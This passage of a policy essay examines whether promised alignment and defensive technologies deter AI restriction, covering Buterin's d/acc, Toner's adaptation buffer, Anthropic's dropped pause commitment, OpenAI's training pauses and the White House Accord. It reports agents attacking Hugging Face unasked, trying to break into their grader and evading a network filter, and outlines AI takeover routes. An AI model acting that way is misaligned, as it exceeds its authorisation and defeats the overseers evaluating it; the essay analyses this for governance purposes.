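OpenAI's compute pledge comes closest to showing the failure in McLaren's "substitution and failure". If the reports are accurate, the company provided only a small part of the compute it had promised before it disbanded the team. But compute was a means of finding a remedy, and researchers might have found one with less, so the broken pledge is weaker evidence than a failed alignment method would be. The record of delivery also cannot show substitution, which would require evidence that someone restricted AI less because of the pledge.

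The four-year goal may come to resemble McLaren's type more closely. If July 2027 passes without a solution that convinces machine-learning and safety researchers, OpenAI will have missed the goal by its own standard. It could fairly say that it never guaranteed success, just as climate modellers can say that their scenarios were not forecasts, but anyone who had counted on the solution would still be without it.

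It is too early to tell whether Anthropic will meet its interpretability target or OpenAI will build its automated researcher on time, and the success of agents on ten measurable failures doesn't settle either question. OpenAI's claim will be easier to assess if outside researchers can give the system unpublished questions, as Kirgis and colleagues did. Before anyone can assess Anthropic's target, the company would have to specify which problems count and how often its tools must find them.

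## Defensive technologies as an alternative to restriction

Relying on defensive technology takes less faith than relying on a way to align superintelligence, because much of the technology already exists. It also appeals to people who distrust restriction, because nobody has to stop building anything. But its best-known advocates disagree about whether defence can replace restriction or needs restriction to work.

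### Buterin's change of position

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wanted people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without handing power to a central authority. His four areas were infrastructure that survives a war or a broken supply chain, protection against disease, computer security, and tools that help people judge what is true. His examples include air filters, vaccines that people can make locally from published designs, and Community Notes, Twitter's fact-checking system, which favours notes that users across the political spectrum approve.

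Buterin expects defence to reduce the need for coercion. With faster vaccines, governments have less reason to go after people who spread a disease, and with a more secure internet, they have less reason to invade people's privacy to pursue hackers. In both cases defence substitutes for restriction, so governments can drop the restriction without harm if the defence works. He was also "very uneasy" about arguments for slowing technology down, because he thought even a decade's delay would forgo enormous benefits. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter summarised his essay as a case for building defensive technologies rather than giving governments control of AI.

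Yet Buterin did not think that defence was enough for the most advanced AI, and wrote that his programme "does not yet address" superintelligence. He reported nine small online polls that asked whether people would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years or let a single company, government or international body have it ten years before anyone else. Most respondents chose delay in every poll. Buterin wondered whether a ban on research into extremely advanced AI might be more popular than licensing, which leaves development to a few firms, but he did not propose a way to achieve a ban.

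One of Buterin's reasons for optimism also supports restriction. He argued that newer technology often repairs the damage from older technology, and gave the recovery of the ozone layer as an example. He credited the recovery to international agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, which acts at the source by limiting the production of ozone-destroying chemicals.

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin responded to the objection that had impressed him most, which came from people in AI safety. They told him that defence might suffice if strong AI were fifty years away, but that if it were three years away, someone would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. He accepted that his first essay on the subject had offered no specific strategy for this and set out what he would support if the risk was high and time was short.

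His first choice is legal liability. Victims could sue the users of an AI system and the companies that build it or offer it as a service. He also suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years if he became convinced that liability was too weak. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that shuts it down unless three international bodies sign an authorisation every week. The signatures would authorise all such hardware or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its own army. The bodies would withhold them only if AI close to superintelligence showed signs of causing a catastrophe.

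This restriction is severe but conditional. The weekly signature would preserve the signatories' power to act on bad news, but it would not help them recognise the danger in time.

Buterin calls both measures "temporary stopgaps" because he expects anything a supercomputer can do to be possible on a laptop about five years later. People would use that time to build defences. Between 2023 and 2025 he therefore moved from proposing defence without a definite plan for restriction to proposing defence that may depend on restriction. Taking criticism of his defensive programme seriously led him to support more restriction, which is the opposite of deterrence, though one person's change of mind is little evidence about how legislators respond.

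### Restriction as a way to buy time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the available time an "adaptation buffer". It runs from when the best models gain a dangerous ability to when that ability becomes widely available. The first model to have it may need a world-class computing cluster, but a high-end gaming chip in a laptop is often enough only a couple of years later.

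Toner opposes trying to keep a fixed AI ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, away from terrorists forever. She asks the reader to imagine that building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

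Toner does support limited restriction. If developers keep new models private for a while and openly available equivalents appear only months or years later, the operators of power grids and other critical systems have longer to prepare. Toner would also give them more time by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. She explicitly excludes frontier development from her argument. Export controls can limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, even though they can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement. A legislator who remembers only her title might drop a restriction on frontier development because they mistakenly think she argued against it.

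The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* is more sceptical of restriction. It accepts that people may misuse AI but points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken enormous effort, including inspections, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, even though governments had enriched uranium to track. Someone who rejects restriction on these grounds would reject it even if no defensive technology existed, so this would not be mitigation deterrence.

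*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats defence as one form of adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving him access to secret files. The company can make it harder for him to find the staff's names and addresses (avoidance), train the staff to recognise such emails (defence, in the paper's narrower sense), and store false documents among the real ones so that the stolen files are worth less (remedy).

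"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes adaptation as a complement to "capability-modifying" measures, which include restriction and safeguards such as filters on a model's answers. These measures become less practical as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Users can also remove many safeguards. Filters can block legitimate uses too, since one that rejects questions about viruses hinders medical students as well as terrorists.

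The price of reaching a given level of AI capability is falling, but Bernardi and colleagues think that controls on whichever systems are most advanced at the time may stay feasible for longer than controls on a fixed level of capability. They also recommend a form of restriction in which companies release their most advanced models in stages, to give society time to adapt.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) suggest that governments and funders may do well to delay or halt technologies that increase a risk while bringing forward those that reduce it. The forum post *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* traces the idea to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The approach requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues find both possible only in some cases.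 They add that it is "not a substitute" for broader governance of innovation. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), still includes the option to delay or halt.

Buterin described d/acc as a rebranding of this idea, although in 2023 he explained how to speed up the protective technologies, not how to slow down the others. Of these texts, his first essay comes closest to proposing defence instead of restriction, but it does not propose this for superintelligence. So if defence deters restriction, it will probably be because decision-makers follow the advice about defence and ignore the advice about buying time.

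### Why adaptation is the closer climate parallel

Defensive technology is more like adapting to climate change than like removing carbon. Carbon removal, if it works, takes back an emission before it has done most of its damage, while a sea wall limits flooding after the sea has risen. Similarly, defensive technology leaves the dangerous model available but makes attacks that use it fail or do less harm. Bernardi and colleagues also draw this comparison, likening capability modification to cutting emissions and societal adaptation to climate adaptation.

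Sandbrink and colleagues start from a different climate example, low-emission technology. Solar panels cut emissions at the source by replacing coal plants. The AI equivalent would be a safer kind of system that people choose instead of a dangerous one, whereas better vaccines or software repairs don't replace the dangerous system.

The difference affects how deterrence could happen. McLaren's "substitution" comes about because a climate modeller can subtract a tonne of expected removal from the tonnes that a country must stop emitting. There is no similar way to subtract a sea wall from a power station's emissions, or to work out how many repaired programs make up for one large training run. Defence is therefore less likely to replace restriction through an explicit calculation, though it could still do so by making the danger seem bearable. This distinction is an inference that no study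 has tested for AI.

Some climate campaigners refused for years to discuss adaptation because they saw it as giving up. In 1992 Al Gore, then an American senator, called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness, an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time". *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, quotes this remark and reports that Gore had changed his mind by 2008. By then adaptation had been neglected in favour of emission cuts for decades, and many of the places that needed it most got it late and without enough money. The essay concludes that setting adaptation against prevention was a mistake, and warns people in AI safety not to repeat it.

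The history supports the warning only in part. It is good evidence that neglecting adaptation did harm, but we can't know from it whether more enthusiasm for adaptation in the 1990s would have weakened efforts to cut emissions, because we have no comparison case. Adaptation has since become an ordinary part of climate policy. An OECD estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite puts it at 27% of climate finance, but we can't tell from that share whether the money came at the expense of emission cuts.

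Gore also doubted that people would react in time. For a sea wall, "in time" can mean decades. For AI it may mean months.

### Early access for defenders

AI developers have begun to put the idea of a buffer into practice. In 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders instead of releasing it to everyone. OpenAI has a cyber-defence programme called Daybreak, and the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit parent, has funded "AI resilience".

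Giving defenders early access to a model depends on restricting everyone else's access. A model that can find a security hole for someone who wants to repair it can find the same hole for someone who wants to break in, so defenders gain an advantage only by having the model first. If a company released it to everyone on the same day, attackers could start searching at once, and they would need to find only one hole that the defenders had missed. A developer that commits to giving defenders early access has therefore restricted its own release, even if it describes this purely as defence.

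But the restriction covers release, not training, so the developer can build its next model while defenders protect themselves against the current one. The programme might lead a government to decide that the company is handling the problem and abandon a rule on large training runs. That would be mitigation deterrence if the government would otherwise have passed the rule. Money for resilience, by contrast, limits nobody. Whether it adds to restriction or replaces it depends on whether governments also restrict AI.

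The developer also decides who counts as a defender, and may find it easier to work with large software companies than with a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. People in Buterin's polls disliked the idea of one group having powerful AI first, although a head start of some months for many organisations is much milder than the ten-year monopoly he asked about. Giving more defenders early access is fairer but makes the model harder to keep secure. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request. Developers can reduce the risk of a leak by letting defenders use a model on the developers' own servers.

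Relying on defence shifts work and expense from the AI developer to other people. The developer profits from the model, while hospitals, power companies and unpaid programmers have to repair their systems because of it. A developer that doesn't bear this burden has less reason to slow down, which is moral hazard in the economic sense. Buterin's proposal to make owners liable for hijacked equipment would improve security, but it would put more of the loss on the owners. Making the developer liable as well would shift some of that loss back to the developer.

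The number of flaws that a programme finds is a poor guide to how much safer it makes people. Reporting a flaw protects nobody until a programmer writes a repair and users install it, and a list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous if it leaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders find 1,000 serious flaws in a widely used system, programmers repair 300 of them, and users install each repair on 60% of machines. The average machine is then protected from only 180 of the 1,000 flaws. If defenders had found only 400 flaws but programmers had repaired them all, the same installation rate would protect the average machine from 240.

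### How much a few months can achieve

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards. The estimate is therefore a rough measure of how long Toner's buffer lasts in computer security.

Software repairs can take months to reach users after they are released. In March 2017, Microsoft released a repair for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry malware used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Also in May 2017, thieves began stealing a huge amount of personal data from the credit agency Equifax through a different flaw, for which a repair had been available since March.

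A calculation with assumed values shows how the buffer and the speed of repair interact. Suppose defenders need one month to use a new frontier model to find a flaw, and programmers need another month to write the repair. As users then install it, the share of unprotected machines halves every month, two months or year. The table gives the share still unprotected when attackers obtain an open model of equal ability. The last column adds a six-month delay in open release to the shorter of the two lags.

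| Time for the unprotected share to halve | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 2 months | 50% | 18% | 6% |
| 12 months | 89% | 75% | 63% |

The first row might describe phones that update themselves, and the last, factory controls or hospital equipment that the owner can't easily switch off. A seven-month lag is nearly enough without further restriction if users install patches quickly, but if they are slow, most machines remain open to attack even with the extra delay.

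The extra six months help most in the middle row, where they cut the unprotected share by 44 percentage points, compared with about 25 in each of the other two rows. Delay and defence are complements here because the delay is worth little unless people use it to put defences in place. Similarly, in Gan's model of competing companies, labs had the most reason to slow down when safety research worked moderately well.

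AI could shorten the first two steps. If defenders found and repaired the flaw immediately, the share still unprotected after four months would fall from 50% to 25% in the middle row, but only from 89% to 79% in the last row, because faster discovery does little for owners who cannot install the repair.

The calculation is too favorable to defenders in some ways, because it assumes that they find every important flaw and that attackers wait for the open model. But an attacker can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack machines that haven't installed it. Attackers also don't need to breach most machines if breaching one unprotected power company is enough. However, defenders will have a better model by the time attackers have a model as good as the old one. Toner thinks this advantage helps to some extent in some cases, but she treats it as one part of using the buffer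 well. The institute's estimate may also change, and a model that matches another on test tasks may be better or worse in a real attack.

Biological defences take longer. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators first authorised a vaccine on the basis of large trials that December. Even this extraordinarily fast programme took about eleven months, and most people then had to wait for a dose. The four-to-seven-month estimate covers only cyber tasks, so the lag for biological abilities may differ, but it would have to be much longer to allow time for a vaccine programme.

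Buterin hopes to shorten the time between the start of a pandemic and a widely available vaccine or other protection to one month. In his second essay, he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within about two months because air filters slow its spread and enough people wear masks when a pocket detector finds the virus and stay at home when they test positive. Later in the essay, he considers what to do if dangerous AI is five years away. Both dates may be reasonable guesses, but if both are right, the defences will arrive more than a decade after dangerous AI.

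Some biological measures are quicker, such as the stockpiles of protective equipment and checks on synthetic DNA orders that Toner lists. These involve far fewer organisations than improving the air in every school and office. She thought that the buffer for models able to help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote. Delaying a model's release by a few months could therefore be very useful for software and some biological precautions, but ventilation and new kinds of vaccine would need years. A government that relaxed restrictions because software defence was going well would be overlooking the biological defences that take longer.

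### What defence cannot cover

A buffer exists only if someone notices the dangerous ability before it spreads. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so restricting the release of later models would not help, and only defences already in place would. She also doubts that society could cope with several new threats at once if AI advanced very fast.

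Protection against criminals also does little about a government or company that uses AI to entrench its own power. Buterin fears that AI surveillance could let a few hundred people control a country, and robot armies would remove the need to persuade soldiers. He favours defences that don't depend on central authorities partly for this reason, though encryption, which may protect a dissident's messages, cannot stop a robot army.

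Loss of control is even harder to defend against. Toner says her argument does not cover the risk of AI systems themselves taking over. Although people have long experience adapting to the misuse of new tools, they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

Bernardi and colleagues apply adaptation to one form of the problem, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions because AI seems more efficient, until people can no longer supervise the results. Possible responses they list include limiting automation in high-stakes work, requiring human approval, and creating powers to remove a harmful AI decision-maker from a critical role. The first two are rules about AI, and the third works only while people are still able to use those powers. They also suggest investing heavily in alignment, so adaptation here relies partly on the other promised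 solution. They warn that some damage could become permanent before institutions respond.

Buterin argues that defence can help even against a hostile AI. He says such an AI could take over the world by hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. Computer security, disease control and tools for judging information would defend against these. If all three routes were blocked, a takeover would be much harder, whatever the AI wanted. The same defences would also be useful against human attackers, so people can support them without agreeing on how likely a takeover is.

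This is a good argument that defence reduces the risk, but not that it removes it. The list covers only the routes people have thought of, and a system would not need to break into institutions that had already handed it their decisions. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin himself wrote that once AIs are more powerful than humans, no force can restore the balance. His longer-term answer was to join people and machines, beginning with brain–computer interfaces, so that the superintelligence would not be separate from humanity. That technology does not yet work at the scale needed either. In the meantime he relies partly on hardware limits, arguing that a ten- to hundredfold cut in compute could determine whether people defeat a runaway AI.

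## The reasons developers and governments gave for restricting or not restricting

Buterin explained at length why he came to favour restriction as well as defence. Executives, governors and presidents usually explain themselves more briefly, in policy documents, veto messages and speeches. These sources show which reasons someone was willing to give in public, but not which of them caused the decision. A politician may cite a reason he doesn't believe, or leave out the one that mattered most because it would embarrass him or because he takes it for granted.

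People behind the same decision can explain it differently. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) pointed to unclear evidence of danger, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company could hardly build alone. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of the policy, presented the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as mainly a correction of design flaws, and added that he had long known the prospects for regulation were poor. These accounts are compatible, but someone who read only one would classify the decision differently depending on which one it was.

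Anthropic said it changed the commitment because rivals would not wait. That is more believable than a claim that alignment research was going so well that the commitment was no longer needed, because it is less flattering to Anthropic, although it also shifts some of the responsibility to rivals.

The table lists the main decisions and proposals. Its last column shows what part a technical solution played in the stated reasons. The people who made these decisions and proposals did not describe them in terms of mitigation deterrence, so sorting them this way is an inference.

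| Decision or proposal | Effect on restriction | Stated reasons | Part played by a technical solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Italy oppose EU rules for general-purpose AI (2023) | Opposed | European firms' chances in a global race | None |
| California's governor vetoes SB 1047 (September 2024) | Refused | Rule aimed at the wrong models, harm to innovation | None |
| US AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Refused | Innovation, competition with China | Funds safety research, but not as a replacement for rules |
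| Anthropic drops its pause commitment (February 2026) | Weakened | Competitors, unclear evidence, no regulation | Safeguards would not be ready in time, and pausing could end safety research |
| OpenAI pauses training (August and September 2026) | Adopted for a time | Agents acting outside their instructions | Missing safeguards were a reason to stop |
| Amodei calls for slower progress (September 2026) | Proposed | AI speeding up its own development, the Hugging Face attack | Alignment needs more time |
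| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary controls, no law | Companies are responsible for their own technology | Companies promise controls and audits |

### How Anthropic's pause commitment ended

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the safety requirements.

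Anthropic defined the early safety levels in detail and left the later ones largely open. It hoped that by the time its models reached those later levels, the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help put in place safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone.

The evidence was much less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

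The safeguards were also further away than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on how to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. RAND described its highest security level as "currently not possible". Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that within two years its models would have abilities that, as people understood the old policy, required protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build this protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect, such as releasing models only in very limited settings.

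This is almost the reverse of mitigation deterrence. Anthropic loosened its commitment when it expected the remedy not to arrive in time, which is when the commitment would have forced it to stop. Regulation, as much as technology, had failed to arrive.

Anthropic's reasoning rests partly on the safety research it expects to do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 2026) describes what could happen if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. The least careful companies would set the pace, and responsible ones "would lose their ability to do safety research". Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. *The Checklist*, an earlier essay on the company's safety strategy, called staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority for the period before AI transforms society, because safety work depends on access to the latest technology. Someone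 who expected nothing from that research would lose this reason for staying at the frontier, but could still fear that careless rivals would set the pace.

An appendix to version 3.0 helps separate the two influences. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its leading competitors can show that they have contained the risk, it commits to delaying until it matches them. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

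Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors. Anthropic says there that it would restrict itself again if it had a significant lead. A lead would remove the pressure of the race but leave Anthropic's hopes for alignment unchanged, so by its own account rivalry did more than optimism to end the unconditional commitment. The appendix is only a statement of intent, since Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead and may resume development once it thinks the lead is gone.

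Karnofsky's own argument relies less on rivalry than Anthropic's official one. Anthropic calls the problem one of collective action, but he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He thought slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same, but he found that implausible. He also expected that a company that stopped alone while the evidence was unclear would mostly seem to be crying wolf. He left open that a pause by one company could some day be the best way to raise the alarm.

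*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely accused it of breaking its word, and that some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worth nothing. A commenter on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, but points out that it had always kept the right to revise the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

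### A promise to restrict later

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion also argues that conditional commitments had displaced stronger restriction from the start. By this account, people worried about AI had to choose about three years earlier between pressing governments to limit the computing power a company may use for training and developing tests for dangerous abilities, then persuading companies to promise restraint if a model failed. The commenter roughly estimates that 60% of the talent and money in AI safety moved to the second approach.

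If these people would otherwise have campaigned, with some success, for immediate limits, then the promise of a restriction deterred an actual one. In the climate policy cases the promise is of a technology, but the mechanism is similar, because a company that promises to stop when a model becomes dangerous gives everyone else a reason to wait.

A reply in the same discussion rejected the second assumption. Its writer had seen almost no political support for slowing AI down immediately, and more for rules that depend on what a model can do. If so, the conditional commitments displaced very little. The commenter agreed that a slowdown had never had much support, but thought a short pause would have been worthwhile, mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely. Nobody can check this because no such pause took place.

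### Unsolved alignment as a reason to slow down

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation without being asked to. They also tried to break into the software that was grading them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI afterwards paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it put new safeguards in place.

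A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had slipped past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

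OpenAI restricted itself in both pauses because it had no remedy, so unsolved alignment led to restriction rather than deterring it. Hopes for a remedy could still affect how long such a pause lasts, because it ends when the developer judges its safeguards good enough, and the developer loses money every week until then.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for a slowdown across the industry. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He also thought that a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies take enough time to align their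 models, with outside evaluators working inside each company to confirm that they did. He did not propose halting training.

Amodei's essay links to an open letter that was also titled "pacing the frontier". Zvi had discussed the idea in August. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he traced much of the disagreement about slowing down to different expectations of how fast AI will advance. On this view, two people could be equally hopeful about alignment and still disagree about a slowdown because one expects dangerous systems much sooner.

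Amodei has changed his mind about the timing of a pause. He thinks one made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities.

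This makes restriction and alignment research complements. As in the earlier example of a regulator, the value of a delay depends on how much it raises the chance of a solution arriving. In effect, Amodei argues that a year of delay would have raised that chance very little in 2023 but would raise it a lot now. This view is convenient for Amodei, whose company grew enormously in between, but that doesn't make it wrong. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* draws the same connection for automated alignment research, because even if AI systems do most of the work, how much they achieve depends on how much time they have.

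According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Meta restricted one release because of a known problem, which could support either his view that companies can manage such problems individually or Amodei's view that the problems are serious enough to justify holding models back.

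### How near the solution seems

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessment, testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit the speed of development, to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and "I believe it is possible to build AI safely". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

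Of the reasons given for these decisions, Amodei's is the closest to an admission of mitigation deterrence, because he says his company would have restricted itself more if it had not expected a solution. Whether the effect is harmful depends on whether he is right about alignment.

The hypothetical is open to doubt. Anthropic argued in February that a developer who stopped alone would leave the least careful companies to set the pace, and that argument would still apply if Anthropic lost its confidence. A company that thought nobody could build AI safely might also keep developing it in order to warn people. Still, the remark shows how a belief in an eventual solution can underlie a decision without appearing among the main reasons, since Anthropic's February announcement did not mention that belief.

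Amodei also said AI systems will probably be among the best tools for defending against other AI that someone builds carelessly or uses maliciously. This gives defenders a reason to want frontier development to continue, but he did not use it to argue against the speed limits he was proposing. It is the main reason given for these decisions that involves defensive technology.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project objected that Amodei wanted too little restriction. He wrote that researchers were more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so the United States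 would probably need an agreement with China.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

If solving the remaining alignment problem takes only a year or two, American companies might be able to take that time without falling behind, and a treaty would be useful but perhaps not essential. If it takes ten years, a slowdown by one country would end long before the problem was solved. An over-optimistic estimate could therefore weaken restrictions even if everyone supports some, because it leads people to ask for national limits when the problem requires international ones. Lifland thinks Amodei is making this mistake, but acknowledges that he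 is partly reading between the lines. Amodei had listed coordination with China among his aims in September.

### Governments that declined to regulate

Governments rarely cited alignment as a reason for not regulating frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required companies to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Newsom objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also worried that it could curtail innovation.

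Newsom warned that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". Guest and colleagues used the same phrase about alignment work, which they feared might make people think regulation unnecessary. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not suggest in his veto message that researchers would soon make the bill unnecessary, so the message is no evidence that a promised solution deterred regulation.

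France's reasons for changing its position had more to do with industry. In 2022 it proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and called for companies to regulate themselves, so that European firms could emerge in what the three governments called a global race. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) connects the change with Mistral, a French AI company that raised €105 million in June 2023. One of Mistral's co-founders, Cédric O, a former minister and founding member of President Macron's party, warned that the cost of complying with the act could kill the company.

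Kraus describes a wider retreat in 2025. The G7 countries had agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, but their 2025 statement on AI did not include the word "safety". He attributes the shift to the Trump administration's influence, competition with China, industry lobbying, and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. He does not mention confidence that somebody would solve alignment.

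Some American politicians doubted the danger, or the motives of those who warned about it. Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris summit in February 2025. Senator Ted Cruz linked a group's safety standards to what he called censorship around race and gender under the previous administration. A politician who thinks safety is a cover for left-wing policy can oppose restrictions without appealing to a promised solution.

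The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes closer to pairing a technical remedy with weaker rules. One section, on removing "red tape", warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy. Another called for investment in breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness against attack. The plan justified this research by the difficulty of relying on unpredictable systems in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It did not argue that the research would replace rules. The plan could still deter restrictions if readers saw the research as an adequate replacement, but no one has published evidence of this effect.

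The British government also funded alignment research while putting off a law. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In July 2025, the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that began with about £15 million. A government update on AI in September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill.

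Kraus reports that the government was already delaying legislation in the first half of 2025, before the fund existed, which is evidence against the idea that the fund replaced the bill. A minister might already have expected progress on alignment, but the fund's £15 million is a small sum for a government relying on research to replace regulation. Newspapers at the time mentioned a different motive, staying in line with Washington.

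### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, American companies explicitly offered a promise instead of the rule others had asked for. The promise covered their conduct, not the delivery of a technical breakthrough. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the signatories.

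President Trump called this "self-policing", according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

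The accord leaves much to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it creates no common government auditor and no single method of testing, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Zuckerberg praised the accord for giving people more confidence that each company's technology would work as intended. Guest and colleagues feared this kind of reassurance, and here it came from the head of a company and rested on controls whose quality no outsider could yet judge.

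It is harder to say whether the accord deterred a law. Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown before he signed it, so a binding law from his administration was already unlikely. Congress could have acted without him, and OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules earlier in the month. The accord deterred restriction if members of Congress who would have supported such rules decided that it was enough. The signatories noted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law as the technology develops, and Amodei proposed legislation two months later.

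Trump also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials, on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, the group is due to publish a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Its recommendations may show whether the government treats the voluntary controls as a first step or as a reason to do nothing more.

### Safeguards that made rules possible

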